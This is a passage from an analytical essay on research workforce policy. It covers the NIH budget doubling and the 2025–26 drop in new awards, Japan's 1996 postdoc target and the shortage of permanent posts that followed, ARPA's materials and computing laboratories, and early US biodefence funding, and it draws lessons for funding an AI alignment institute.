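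Freeman and Van Reenen propose that each grant include an extra payment that the university must put into a stabilisation fund, which would support researchers when budgets level off. They also suggest diverting some tax credits for corporate research into a fund for basic research. They admit that the results of either idea are hard to predict.

Their analysis doesn't really separate the effects of the surge and the freeze. Had the budget kept growing by a few per cent a year after inflation, the same rapid start would have left far fewer people stranded. New awards would still have fallen, because multi-year grants already made would have taken up much of the budget, but they would have fallen by less. The strongest evidence from NIH is therefore against stopping suddenly, while the evidence against starting quickly is mostly theoretical.

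### What the extra money bought

The number of scientific papers shows surprisingly little sign of the budget doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen cite an analysis by Frederick Sachs showing that biomedical publications from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, without accelerating. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific articles also did not increase between 1995 and 2005, even though these fields received a larger share of the country's basic research budget.

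The number of papers is a poor measure of the benefit, however. Papers can take years to appear, and a larger grant may produce a better paper instead of a second one. Freeman and Van Reenen say they cannot rule out that the money produced more and better science, because they do not know what would have happened without it. Most biomedical scientists believed that it had, though they were not neutral judges.

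Sampat calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best", but is more positive about NIH research in general. About a quarter of important drugs benefited from NIH funding at a late stage of development, and nearly all have at least indirect links to publicly funded research. These findings are a good reason to think a larger NIH budget will eventually lead to more drugs, but they do not show what the additional money achieved between 1998 and 2003, since some of those links would have existed under the old budget.

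The growth in research capacity and expertise is easier to see, and much of it lasted, although the glut of researchers also got worse. NIH funded 33,703 research grants in 1998 and 46,081 in 2003. The total did not fall over the next four years of nearly flat budgets, and it stood at 47,181 in 2007. Freeman and Van Reenen exaggerate when they write in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the fall in real spending largely undid the doubling. They estimate that real spending rose 66%, by an index of biomedical research prices, and then fell 10.9% by 2007, which would leave it nearly 50% above its 1998 level.

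The doubling also did not cause the rise in grant holders' ages. The share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22% in 1980 to 3% in 2005, but the decline began well before 1998. Kwon's *Age-Related Bias in NIH Awards* reports a study that found the number of grant holders under 46 fell between 1982 and 2014. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute the change mainly to the way laboratories work, with young scientists spending longer as postdocs under senior ones. They criticise NIH for not using its billions of additional dollars to fix this. The median age at a first major grant has since levelled off at about 42, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026).

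### Fellowships compared with jobs on research grants

If research grants train so many people more or less by accident, it seems natural to replace some of those grants with funding designed for training. An NIH task force recommended this for graduate students, calling for fewer research assistants, whom professors pay from project grants, and more fellows and trainees. Unlike fellows, trainees are chosen by a university and paid from an NIH training grant.

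Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) found in *Training the scientific workforce* that additional fellowships and traineeships raised enrolment in biomedical programmes, particularly among women. But former research assistants were more likely than former fellows and trainees to take research jobs in the United States. The difference was between 4.6 and 11 percentage points, according to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*. One explanation is that professors have a strong incentive to train research assistants well, because their projects depend on the assistants' work. Fellows bring their own money and may get less supervision. They may also have a wider choice of careers, in which case the difference would be weaker evidence that they were trained less well.

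More funding doesn't necessarily help students finish sooner. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that when the share of students with NIH support rose by 1% as a cohort enrolled, the proportion of that cohort finishing within six years fell by nearly 2%. Departments may have admitted weaker applicants, or students may have had less reason to hurry. Increases in support during a cohort's third and fourth years improved completion. These estimates come from only five annual observations and, taken literally, imply that more funding led to fewer doctorates within six years. *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, which uses data on nearly all American science and engineering PhDs since 1950, suggests that each additional government-funded trainee adds roughly one PhD. This result is much more believable, though it covers all of science and engineering.

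A funder has to pay for many more students than will become researchers. As many as 44% of American biomedical graduate students don't finish their training, according to *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, and about a third of those who earn a doctorate leave research completely. At those rates, producing 100 researchers takes about 270 students.

The evidence on postdoctoral fellowships is more favourable. The NBER Digest (2018) summarises a study by Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, who found that NIH's postdoctoral fellowships increased the number of scientists doing NIH-funded research. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* reports a similar pattern for postdoctoral traineeships, but this is only a correlation, and selection committees try to pick people who will succeed anyway. Keeping people in postdoctoral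 jobs for longer does not seem to help. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* reviews research in which longer postdocs did not lead to better academic jobs, and in which biomedical scientists who took a postdoc earned less over their lifetimes than those who skipped it.

These studies follow different people and measure different outcomes, so they don't show that one type of funding is better overall. They are consistent with the idea that doctoral students benefit from working closely on a professor's project, while postdocs benefit from independence. Fellowships also attract applicants. Freeman and Van Reenen cite research by Freeman, Chang and Chiang showing that young people respond strongly to the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships. But NIH has spent little on dedicated training. In 2022, only 2.3% of its budget went to training grants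 for institutions.

### The disruption of 2025 and 2026

NIH recently produced another sharp drop in new awards, this time without reducing its total spending. Fewer early-stage investigators, meaning scientists within ten years of finishing their training who have not yet won a major grant, received one in 2025. NIH (2026) reports these figures for fiscal years, which end in September:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
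|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage applicants | 5,325 | 5,446 | 6,065 |
| Early-stage winners | 1,587 | 1,423 | 1,144 |
| Share of early-stage applicants funded | 29.8% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Share of established applicants funded | 31.9% | 27.3% | 19.6% |

One cause was a change in accounting. NIH usually pays for a project one year at a time, but from June 2025 it had to spend half of its remaining money for new and renewed research grants on paying for entire projects in advance. Paying for a five-year project in advance uses money that could have covered the first year of five projects. The change should leave more money for new grants in later years, because NIH will already have paid for those projects. Until then, researchers face a shortage that can easily last longer than a postdoc's contract.

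The shortage affected established scientists about as much as early-stage ones. People who were new to NIH but more than ten years past their training did worst. The number of them who won funding fell by 37% between 2023 and 2025.

The number of early-stage winners then rebounded to 1,648 in 2026, which NIH (2026) announced as a record. That is only slightly more than the 1,609 in 2022, and some of these scientists would probably have won grants in 2025 in a normal year. Because of the 2025 delays, NIH had also extended the period in which people count as early-stage, according to *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026). The average for 2025 and 2026 is 1,396, which is 12% below the 2023 figure.

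Junior researchers also depend on grants to established laboratories, which pay most of their salaries. The number of NIH grants fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to just under 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026, according to AAMC, even though NIH spent its full budget for outside research in both years. Uncertainty may have done further damage, because universities often didn't learn until late in the year which projects would receive money. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) found in a survey that barely half of young scientists said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. Many of the rest may stay anyway, since people often threaten to leave a job and then don't.

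The effects on training will take longer to appear. NIH made fewer training and career development awards in both 2025 and 2026. Undark's *The Uncertain and Shifting Future of Ph.D.s in Science* (2025) reports that some universities reduced or paused PhD admissions. A student who would have started a doctorate in 2025 at age 25 would typically have won a first major NIH grant around 2041.

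## Japan's plan for ten thousand postdocs

In July 1996 the Japanese Cabinet adopted the country's first Science and Technology Basic Plan, which covered the five fiscal years to March 2001. The plan committed the government to supporting 10,000 postdocs and other young researchers by the final year. Japan was deliberately setting out to create postdocs, whereas the United States had acquired most of its medical postdocs as a by-product of research grants.

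The plan came from the Council for Science and Technology, which the prime minister chaired. In its 1996 recommendation, *諮問第23号「科学技術基本計画について」に対する答申（概要）* (copy from the education ministry, MEXT), the council argued that Japan had few postdocs compared with America and Europe, and that a postdoc should become a normal step in a research career. The council was also worried about the economy, as companies had cut their research spending three years in a row from fiscal 1992. It wanted the government to spend about 17 trillion yen on science over five years.

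The council also wanted one support worker for every researcher in the national laboratories and one for every two in the universities, and it wanted two fellowship schemes for foreign scientists to grow from 760 places to about 2,050. But neither the overview nor the chapter on personnel contains a target for permanent research posts. The council asked employers to treat postdoctoral work as equal to regular research experience, and hoped that companies would offer people with doctorates better terms. The state therefore set the number of people entering temporary research jobs but left it to universities and companies to decide how many could stay.

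The council also wanted more researchers on fixed-term contracts. This was reasonable in a country where many people stayed with one employer for life, since researchers who move take ideas and skills with them. But fixed terms only benefit researchers if there are jobs for them at the next career stage. The government recognised this in its third plan, for 2006 to 2010. The Council for Science and Technology Policy's *Japan's Science and Technology Basic Policy Report* calls for several universities to switch to fixed terms together and for company researchers to change jobs more often.

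### A target met a year early

Government programmes supported 3,965 people in fiscal 1995 and reached 10,000 in fiscal 1999, a year ahead of schedule, growing by about 26% a year. The 1995 figure comes from *第1期及び第2期科学技術基本計画において定量目標の明示された施策の達成状況* (2004), an evaluation by the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP).

Many of these people were doctoral students rather than postdocs. The budget for fiscal 2002 included 11,127 places, of which 3,305 were for doctoral students and 1,653 for postdocs from abroad, according to a breakdown that NISTEP reproduces. That leaves about 6,200 for all other postdocs.

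Graduate schools were growing at the same time. The council had asked for more graduate students, though it said universities should take account of the demand for them. The number of master's students rose from 115,902 in 1996 to 142,830 in 2000, according to MEXT's *大学院関連参考資料集* (2026). It had already risen by half in the four years before the plan. The number of people entering doctoral courses peaked at about 18,200 in 2003.

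The government kept the target after meeting it. For fiscal 2001 to 2005, the ministry (MEXT) still aimed to support about 10,000 young researchers, and in its *施策目標５－４ 優れた研究者・技術者の養成・確保* (2015) it judged that progress was largely smooth. By fiscal 2018 Japan had about 16,000 postdocs, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's policy history, *日本の科学技術イノベーション政策の変遷2021* (2021).

### The shortage of permanent posts

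A target for temporary posts implies a need for permanent ones, and that need was predictable in 1996. If 10,000 postdocs stay for three years each, about 3,300 finish every year. If people hold a permanent post for 30 years, 10,000 permanent posts produce only about 330 openings a year. Giving even half of the postdocs permanent research posts would require about 50,000 such posts, assuming nobody else applied for them.

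Japan had about 185,000 full-time university teachers across all subjects in 2016. If each post opened up once every 30 years, there would be about 6,200 openings a year, roughly a third of the number of people who started doctorates in 2003. The comparison is rough. Some doctoral students already had jobs, others returned to their home countries, and some never finished. But universities also hired people without doctorates, and many of the openings were in subjects that had few postdocs.

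Meanwhile, universities were adopting fixed-term contracts for their teachers. NISTEP gives these figures for contracts under a law that allowed them:

| October of each year (August in 2001) | Universities using fixed terms | Teachers on fixed terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 21 | 99 |
| 1999 | 66 | 579 |
| 2000 | 94 | 1,312 |
| 2001 | 147 | 2,884 |
| 2002 | 196 | 5,248 |

In 2002, fixed-term teachers still held only 5.8% of the posts at national universities. Older staff mostly kept their permanent jobs, so the change mainly affected newcomers. But between 2007 and 2013, the number of permanent teachers at 11 leading research universities fell by about 1,400, while the number on fixed terms rose by about 4,300, according to NISTEP.

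Many young researchers went from one temporary contract to another. A NISTEP survey cited in DIO (2018), the magazine of a trade-union research institute, found that more than half of those who went to work at universities and public research institutes were still on fixed-term contracts three and a half years after their doctorates. Some probably found permanent posts later, since this is early in a research career. In the same issue, Hironori Ayabe of Waseda University criticises the policy of simply expanding the number of researchers. Ayabe thinks the government concentrated on recruiting as many good researchers as it could and treated finding a job afterwards as their own responsibility.

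### Why companies did not hire them

Japanese companies have traditionally hired graduates young and trained them in-house, which leaves little room for someone who arrives at 30 with a specialism. In a 2020 survey that MEXT (2025) cites, 76.6% of companies employed nobody with a doctorate.

But nearly half of those companies, or 35.6% of all the companies in the survey, wanted to. When companies were asked in another survey why they did not hire people with doctorates, 52.6% said they could not find a good match, for instance because nobody applied or nobody had the right specialism. Some 27.7% said they could not put specialised knowledge to use straight away, and 23.6% thought it more efficient to train their own researchers. So reluctance is only part of the explanation. Universities had trained people without much regard for which subjects companies needed, as American physics departments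 had done before 1970.

### How much of this was the plan's fault?

Japan had unemployed PhDs long before 1996. In the 1970s people called them "overdoctors", and JpGU's *GCSYG ２００８年度活動報告書* (2009), a report by young earth scientists, describes how theoretical physicists then tried to solve the problem themselves. The plan therefore enlarged an existing surplus of PhDs. It directly added at most about 6,000 supported places between fiscal 1995 and 1999, some of them for students.

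Slow economic growth made it harder for postdocs to move on to other jobs. Companies were cutting research when the government decided to train more researchers, and the council cited those cuts as a reason for public spending. If the economy had recovered quickly, companies might have hired many of the postdocs, and the plan would look much better today. But the plan had no provision for reducing the number of trainees if companies didn't hire them.

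The university reform of 2004 came too late to have started the problem. That year the national universities became independent corporations, and the government then cut their basic grants from about 1.24 trillion yen in 2004 to 1.09 trillion in 2015. Universities pay permanent staff largely from these grants, while project grants run out after a few years and so suit temporary staff. The reform is a good explanation for the loss of permanent posts after 2007, but it cannot explain why the number of fixed-term teachers rose fiftyfold between 1998 and 2002, or why the government set a target for postdocs but none for permanent staff.

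The shrinking youth population probably mattered less to the job market than one might expect. Japan has far fewer 18-year-olds than in the 1990s, but a larger share of them go to university. The number of university students passed 3 million for the first time in 2026 (Jiji Press, *Number of University Students in Japan Tops 3 M. for 1st Time*, 2026). Universities may still have avoided permanent appointments because they expected to shrink eventually.

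### Students turn away from the doctorate

Entry to doctoral courses fell 21%, from about 18,200 in 2003 to about 14,400 in 2022. Population decline looks like an obvious cause. The number of 18-year-olds fell by more, 29%, from about 1.68 million in 1997 to 1.19 million in 2016, and this is roughly the group that reached the usual age for starting a doctorate in 2003 and 2022.

However, the number of people who could have started a doctorate did not fall in the same way, because a growing share of young people got degrees. Total graduate enrolment, most of it at master's level, reached a record 284,802 in 2026. The overall figure for doctoral entry also understates the decline. *若手研究者の博士課程修了直後の職務環境の推移* (Yoshioka, Kataoka and colleagues, 2025) points out that more working people and foreigners now take doctorates, while the number of students who go straight on from a master's has been falling.

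The job market seems to have put many of those students off. In a NISTEP survey of people who took a job after their master's degree, 31.1% gave worry about finding work after a doctorate as a reason. This fits the cobweb model, except that the market has been very slow to correct itself. Doctoral entry fell for almost twenty years, and the universities still had more temporary researchers than they could keep. One reason may be that a smaller intake doesn't help people already waiting for permanent posts.

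### Did the postdocs raise research output?

There is some evidence that Japanese science improved around this time. Until about 1995, Japan's share of the world's scientific papers was growing faster than its share of citations. NISTEP found that Japan's share of citations then began to catch up, which suggests that Japanese papers were becoming more influential.

The improvement began too early for the plan to have caused all of it. The first extra postdocs would have needed a year or two to publish, and other researchers would then have needed time to cite their work. Government spending on science also rose, from 12.6 trillion yen in fiscal 1991–1995 to 17.6 trillion in 1996–2000, although a change in definitions makes these totals hard to compare. Grants for young researchers went from 10.8 billion yen in fiscal 1995 to 28 billion in 2000. The government later wrote that postdocs were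 "contributing greatly" to Japanese research. That is believable, since thousands of trained people doing research full time will produce something, but NISTEP's national figures can't show how much.

Japan's position has since weakened. NISTEP's *科学技術指標 2024* (2024) ranks it fifth in the world for the number of papers but 13th for papers among the 10% most cited. Part of the decline is due to the rise of China and other countries, which NISTEP thinks has changed what it means for a paper to be highly cited. The ranking is therefore only weak evidence that the postdocs were unproductive, though it counts against the hope that they would permanently strengthen Japanese science.

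### Later remedies

In its third plan, in 2006, the government acknowledged criticism that postdocs had uncertain careers. It promoted the tenure track, in which young researchers work independently on a fixed-term contract and can then earn a stable job if they pass a strict review. It also aimed to cover the living costs of 20% of doctoral students, noting that nearly 40% of American graduate students reportedly had such support. In 2016 the ministry began a scheme that advertises posts at research institutions to outstanding young researchers.

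A larger package followed in January 2020, with grants of up to ten years for ambitious research and a target of 5,500 more full-time university teachers under 40 by fiscal 2025, about 10% more than in 2016. *40歳未満の大学教員 5年で 5,500人増 研究力強化・若手研究者支援策決定* (2020) reports that the share of teachers under 40 was then 23.4%, and that the government wanted it to exceed 30% eventually. The package finally set a target for jobs, though a full-time teaching post in Japan can still be fixed-term. In 2024 NISTEP reported that university teachers were still ageing, even after allowing for the ageing of the population.

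In 2021 the government started paying doctoral students on a much larger scale. *博士課程修了者のキャリア形成の現状と課題* (Sugasawa, 2025) describes the budget as unprecedented. The number of students entering doctoral programs rose by 4.4% in 2023, to about 15,000, and rose again in 2024. The stipends are a likely cause, since the cost of living is one of the main deterrents to doctoral study. Other explanations are possible, including the return of foreign students after the pandemic.

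Stipends make it cheaper to start a doctorate, but they don't create a job at the end of it. The government has nevertheless returned to numerical targets, with a 2024 plan to roughly triple the number of PhDs per million inhabitants from the fiscal 2020 level, according to NLI Research Institute's *なぜ博士課程への進学者が減少してきたのか* (2025). Whether this ends better than the first attempt depends mostly on whether companies hire the graduates. Hashimoto of NISTEP reports in *博士人材に係る言説に対する現状把握と可視化、情報発信のための方策の考察* (2025) that companies have begun to hire more people with doctorates, though this varies a lot by field and some companies still worry about a mismatch. People who finished doctorates in 2021 were scarcely more likely to go into industry than those who finished in 2012.

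Researchers are not convinced that conditions are improving. Every year, NISTEP asks the same panel of researchers, managers and other experts the same questions. *博士課程進学者の能力低下 研究者・管理者の危機感依然深刻* (2025) reports that in the 2024 survey, the panel again judged the number of able people starting doctorates to be severely insufficient. They most often blamed unclear careers for the low rate at which Japanese students go on to a doctorate. JST's *6th Basic Plan* (2026) reports that in the next survey, a growing number of researchers said conditions had worsened over the previous five years. The government had spent about 43.6 trillion yen on research and development during that time, against a goal of 30 trillion.

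## ARPA's laboratories for materials science and computer science

Japan's government paid for thousands of temporary researchers and left universities and companies to employ them afterwards. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department created in 1958 after Sputnik, began by funding the institutions that would employ researchers. From 1960 it paid twelve universities to set up materials research laboratories, with funding guaranteed for several years. The universities could spend the money on buildings and equipment, hiring professors and training students. In 1962 ARPA also began to support computer science. Both subjects are now ordinary university disciplines, which makes ARPA the strongest case that a government can found a research field on purpose.

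### Why the Pentagon paid for university laboratories

In the 1950s, engineers working on rockets and nuclear reactors kept finding that no available material could survive the conditions they planned for. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, asked what was holding back materials science. The field had too few people because universities lacked facilities, according to Robert Sproull, who later directed ARPA and wrote a history of the programme's early years for the National Academies' *Advances in Materials Research and Development*. Government contracts usually allowed little spending on expensive equipment, and the metallurgists, chemists and physicists who studied solids worked in separate departments.

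Universities and companies already wanted such a programme. The National Academies' *History of the Development of Interdisciplinary Materials Research Centers* records that four universities proposed materials institutes in 1956. The government turned them down, partly because officials doubted it should pay for campus buildings. Research directors at companies such as General Electric and Bell Telephone Laboratories also urged the government to improve university facilities.

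A study for the Air Force recommended a national materials laboratory instead. Nearly everyone opposed this, mostly because it would have moved existing researchers around without training new ones. A committee of federal agencies preferred to expand the universities. It surveyed twelve of them and proposed to raise the annual number of PhDs in the field by about 75%, at a cost of about $21 million a year, as Yost and Vicars of ARPA explain in *The Interdisciplinary Laboratory Program in Materials Sciences* (1962). The Defense Department took the lead because it could sign contracts for five years, while the Atomic Energy Commission was limited to one, and it gave the job to ARPA.

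### How the contracts worked

Each contract lasted four years, and every year ARPA could extend it by another year. A university therefore always had at least three years of funding ahead of it. If ARPA had stopped extending a contract, most doctoral students could have finished and professors would have had time to find other grants. Universities could also risk hiring tenure-track professors, which they could hardly do on annual contracts.

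ARPA repaid the cost of new buildings at 10% a year, but only while the contract lasted. Universities had to borrow the money and pay the interest themselves. Sproull recalls that several university presidents were nervous about trusting the government for a decade, but that it honoured all its commitments.

The contracts were for research on how the composition and structure of materials affect their behaviour, which covers most of the field. A local director and a committee of professors decided which of this research to fund. Part of the money went to central facilities for growing crystals or using electron microscopes, where technicians ran the equipment and students from different departments met. Professors kept their individual grants from other agencies, which made it easier for a director to turn down an eminent colleague.

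Thirty-four universities applied in the first year, and Cornell, Pennsylvania and Northwestern won contracts. Forty-two applied in the second year and eight won. ARPA added a twelfth university in 1962. Yost and Vicars looked for strong faculties and were wary of promises to grow very fast, since a university might have to accept weaker professors and students to meet its targets. ARPA also gave 79 universities a total of $7.7 million for equipment.

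The programme peaked in 1969, when it cost about $19 million. Nearly 600 professors and 2,385 graduate students took part that year, and the laboratories produced 360 PhDs. That is an average of about 50 professors and 30 new PhDs per university.

### What lasted after ARPA left

Around 1970 the Pentagon withdrew from much of its basic research, which also contributed to the fall in physics jobs. The National Science Foundation took over the laboratories in 1972 and required scientists from different disciplines to work on joint projects, which ARPA had only encouraged. It also had less money. By 1985 the number of professors involved had fallen from 600 to 400, and the Foundation had phased out seven laboratories and opened five.

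In 1994 the Foundation began replacing the laboratories with a larger number of smaller centres. Seven of ARPA's original twelve laboratories were still running as centres in 2006, according to the National Research Council's *The National Science Foundation's Materials Research Science and Engineering Centers Program* (2007). Centres have to compete for renewal every six years, so habit alone can't explain why these seven survived. Cornell's centre later won $23.2 million for another six years, Fleischman reports in *Center for Materials Research's NSF Funding Extended, Increased*. But the average centre in 2006 could pay for only about 40% of the work of an average laboratory in 1993, after adjusting for the rising cost of university research.

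Other funders copied ARPA's materials laboratories, and this is better evidence of durable expertise than the survival of the originals. According to the National Academies, the United States had about 28 materials centres by the early 1970s, including several that universities had started without special support. *Data on U.S. Materials Research Laboratories* (Roy and Oevon, 1990) surveyed 38 centres and identified the original funder of 35. State governments had started eleven of those 35, and universities eight.

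University departments changed too, or at least their names did. Lyle Schwartz, writing in the same volume as Sproull, gives these figures for American departments:

| Word in the department's title | 1964 | 1970 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 11 | 29 | 51 |
| Metallurgy | 31 | 21 | 17 |
| Minerals and mining | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Other | 18 | 21 | 17 |
| Total | 69 | 78 | 90 |

By 1985, 40 more departments had "materials" in their titles, but the total number of departments had grown by only 21, so about half of the increase looks like old departments changing their names. Some of the change was in name only, since Roy and Oevon say that 70% of the people in academic materials departments still specialised in metallurgy. But Schwartz reports that by the early 1970s, universities with ARPA laboratories commonly taught ceramics, and sometimes polymers, alongside metals, which few had done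 in 1960.

The new field also acquired a professional society, the Materials Research Society, in 1973. Other scientific societies sponsored each of the 16 symposia at its autumn 1985 meeting. Roy and Oevon published their survey in the society's journal, the *MRS Bulletin*. At Cornell, professors who had worked in the ARPA laboratory helped found several later research centres, including a national facility for making very small structures, according to *From Materials Science to Nanotechnology*.

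The evidence on jobs is weaker. Sproull remembers that the new PhDs had a "marvelous choice of jobs", because companies that develop products need people who can work across disciplines. This is plausible, but Sproull gives no figures. About a third of the laboratories' professors were physicists, and some of their students presumably had the same trouble finding work as other physicists in the 1970s.

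ARPA's programme looks least successful when judged by the number of degrees. Materials departments awarded 12% to 13% more master's degrees and doctorates each year through the 1960s, but so did engineering as a whole. A field growing at that rate would meet the target of 75% more PhDs in less than five years without any special programme. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARPA, because other branches of engineering were also getting federal money, and because materials departments supplied only 19% of the professors in the laboratories, so the count leaves out the students of the physicists and chemists.

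### Computing from 1962

ARPA's computing office began in 1962 with an interest in military command and control, according to Van Atta's history of the agency. Its first director, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, had much broader plans. The office supported thirteen groups at places such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Utah. Each group had 30 to 40 times the budget of a normal research grant and could spend the money as it liked, according to Living Internet's *IPTO*. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that within two years ARPA was giving more to computer science research than all other federal agencies combined.

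Computer science then grew quickly. Six departments in the United States and Canada awarded doctorates in computing in 1965, 56 in 1975 and 148 in 1995. American universities awarded 19 PhDs in computer science in 1966 and more than 900 in 1995. Because there were so few graduates at first, most early departments must also have hired mathematicians and engineers, but the groups that ARPA supported were among the few places that could train specialists for these departments.

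Students from these laboratories also went into companies. ARPA funded computer graphics research at Utah, where three doctoral students from those years, John Warnock, Ed Catmull and Jim Clark, later co-founded Adobe, Pixar and Silicon Graphics respectively. Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office in the late 1960s and then led a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, credited Licklider with laying the foundation for graduate education in computer science. In remarks reprinted by Cadence, a software company, Taylor described most of the important advances in computer technology, including his Xerox group's, as extrapolations of Licklider's vision.

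A field can have plenty of lasting jobs and still run short of people to train newcomers. Demand from companies prevented a glut, but universities worried about who would teach the next generation as the share of new PhDs whose first job was in industry grew steadily between 1975 and 1995.

Computing already had machines, customers and a professional society when ARPA began concentrating a great deal of money on a few universities. *Funding a Revolution* estimates that in the 1950s the government provided about three-quarters of the money in computing, and federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development. The Navy had supported the mathematics of computing since the 1940s.

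### Comparisons with ordinary grants

Sproull thought the materials laboratories were a spectacular success but warned readers not to rely on that opinion. The people who promote educational experiments usually also evaluate them, which is why, Sproull joked, "all education experiments are successful." The proper test compares the laboratories with the same amount spent on ordinary grants for individual projects.

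The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, tried to do this for the National Science Foundation in 1978. It compared 16 laboratories with the universities that received the most project money for materials research. Experts reviewed 690 papers, and MITRE counted citations to more than 2,000. The National Research Council summarises the results, which were mixed:

- The reviewers found no significant difference in how innovative or interdisciplinary the papers were.
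- Papers paid for by block funding had better procedures but contributed less, on average, to research or technology.
- Scientists with ordinary project grants at the same universities wrote papers that attracted more citations.
- The laboratories had much more than their share of the achievements that experts rated in the top 15%, but slightly less than their share of the top 25%.

Schwartz emphasises the major achievements and considers the study favourable. Roy and Oevon read it as showing that block funding did no better than ordinary grants, even though it spared scientists a lot of time writing proposals. Both readings are fair. An earlier, harsher National Academies survey found little or no relationship between the size of a university's block grant and its development as a centre for materials, and no relationship between large block grants and collaboration across disciplines.

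The National Research Council faced the same difficulty in 2007, because nearly every scientist in a centre also had other grants. It concluded that the centres' research was at least as good as that of other programmes, but found no simple measure that set it apart. Its reviewers also informally listed 27 major discoveries in materials between 1960 and 2000. Only five came from American universities, including three from the centres or their predecessors. Most of the rest came from industrial laboratories. Three is quite a good result given the centres' small share of the world's research money, but with numbers this small it could easily be luck.

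Individual cases support block funding more strongly than the averages do. Physicists at Cornell wanted to study materials within thousandths of a degree of absolute zero, but an ordinary National Science Foundation programme turned them down. The materials laboratory paid for the work, which led to the discovery of unexpected changes of state, and ordinary grants followed several years later. At Pennsylvania, the laboratory supported Alan Heeger and Alan MacDiarmid's research on plastics that conduct electricity, for which they shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hideki Shirakawa. The Office of Naval Research was also a major funder of this work, so its success can't be credited to the laboratory alone.

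These evaluations mostly test whether a laboratory produces better research than the same professors would have produced on ordinary grants, and on average it seems not to. They provide less evidence about whether the programme helped to found a discipline. Research of equal quality is a reasonable result if the money also leaves behind buildings, shared equipment and new courses. The comparison may also understate ARPA's influence, because many of the other universities had received its equipment grants or set up centres of their own.

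### Strong universities, eager employers and forgotten failures

ARPA chose universities that were already strong, so their later success proves little about what its funding achieved. The National Research Council, in its review of the modern centres, concluded that a centre may strengthen a university's materials research but cannot create it. That conclusion may be too strong for 1960, when few departments covered materials broadly. Even so, ARPA funded universities with good physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and two of the twelve, MIT and Illinois, had been asking for a materials institute since 1956.

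A fairer test would compare the winners with the universities that ARPA's reviewers visited and then rejected. The reviewers visited eight universities in the first year and twenty in the second, and chose eleven in all. The rejected universities were probably nearly as good, though some won a contract the following year or found money elsewhere.

Electronics, aerospace and computer companies would have hired materials scientists and programmers even without ARPA, and universities would eventually have trained them. ARPA probably sped this up and broadened the training, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

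Survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the successes, is a further problem because it can make a common feature look like the cause of success. Suppose an agency starts ten university programmes, all with long contracts, and two of them establish new disciplines. A historian who studies only those two may recommend long contracts, although the eight failures had them as well.

ARPA's successes are easier to find out about. DARPA's own timeline, *Materials Science*, records that the agency helped establish the field. In the 1960s ARPA also paid three partnerships between universities and companies to develop particular areas of materials technology. According to the National Academies, by the early 1970s only one, between Washington University and the chemical company Monsanto, was still receiving money, and nobody had written a report on the experiment.

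### What an alignment institute could copy

The rolling contract is the easiest feature to copy. It costs no more per year than an annual grant, and it gives a university a reason to appoint permanent staff. The government can't stop funding quickly, but it can decline to add another year if the work is poor. A funder could go further than ARPA and require the university to create a set number of permanent posts.

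Alignment researchers would also benefit from shared equipment. Their equivalent of an electron microscope would be a large computing cluster, with engineers to maintain it and help students use it. An institute should probably be inside a strong university, close to the computer scientists and mathematicians who might take part. Sproull believed that separate research institutes would have lost the informal contact between departments that made the laboratories work.

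Letting laboratories choose their own projects is riskier for alignment than it was for materials science. The Pentagon had a use for almost any good research on materials, so it lost little by letting professors decide. An equally broad alignment contract could pay for capability research. A funder could have outsiders check the results every few years and still let the institute choose its methods.

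Other advantages were specific to the 1960s. Federal research budgets and universities were growing, so a new laboratory didn't have to take posts from an existing department. Congress paid less attention to programme details, and ARPA was a young agency with few rules. ARPA's computing office later lost some of this freedom. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes how the agency made researchers at Stanford restructure a promising proposal around milestones. Les Earnest, a computer scientist there, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

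Demand from industry is the hardest condition to reproduce. Companies wanted materials scientists because better materials made better products, and they would still have wanted them if ARPA had closed. Alignment research also has commercial uses, since customers prefer AI systems that do what they ask, but companies have less reason to pay for research on dangers that mostly affect other people. For that part of the field, a government would have to plan to fund many of the long-term jobs itself.

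## American biodefence after 2001

Weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and politicians, killing five people. Congress wanted vaccines and treatments against biological weapons as soon as possible. The quickest way to get more researchers was to persuade microbiologists who already had laboratories to study different microbes, rather than give universities years to train a new kind of specialist, as ARPA had done.

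Most of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives its budget and the number of research project grants it supported in each fiscal year. The figures for 2005 are partly estimates:

| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget ($ million) | Other budget ($ million) | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
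|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

The biodefence budget grew 28-fold between 2001 and 2003, then levelled off almost as suddenly. NIAID expected only $6 million more in 2006 than in 2005.

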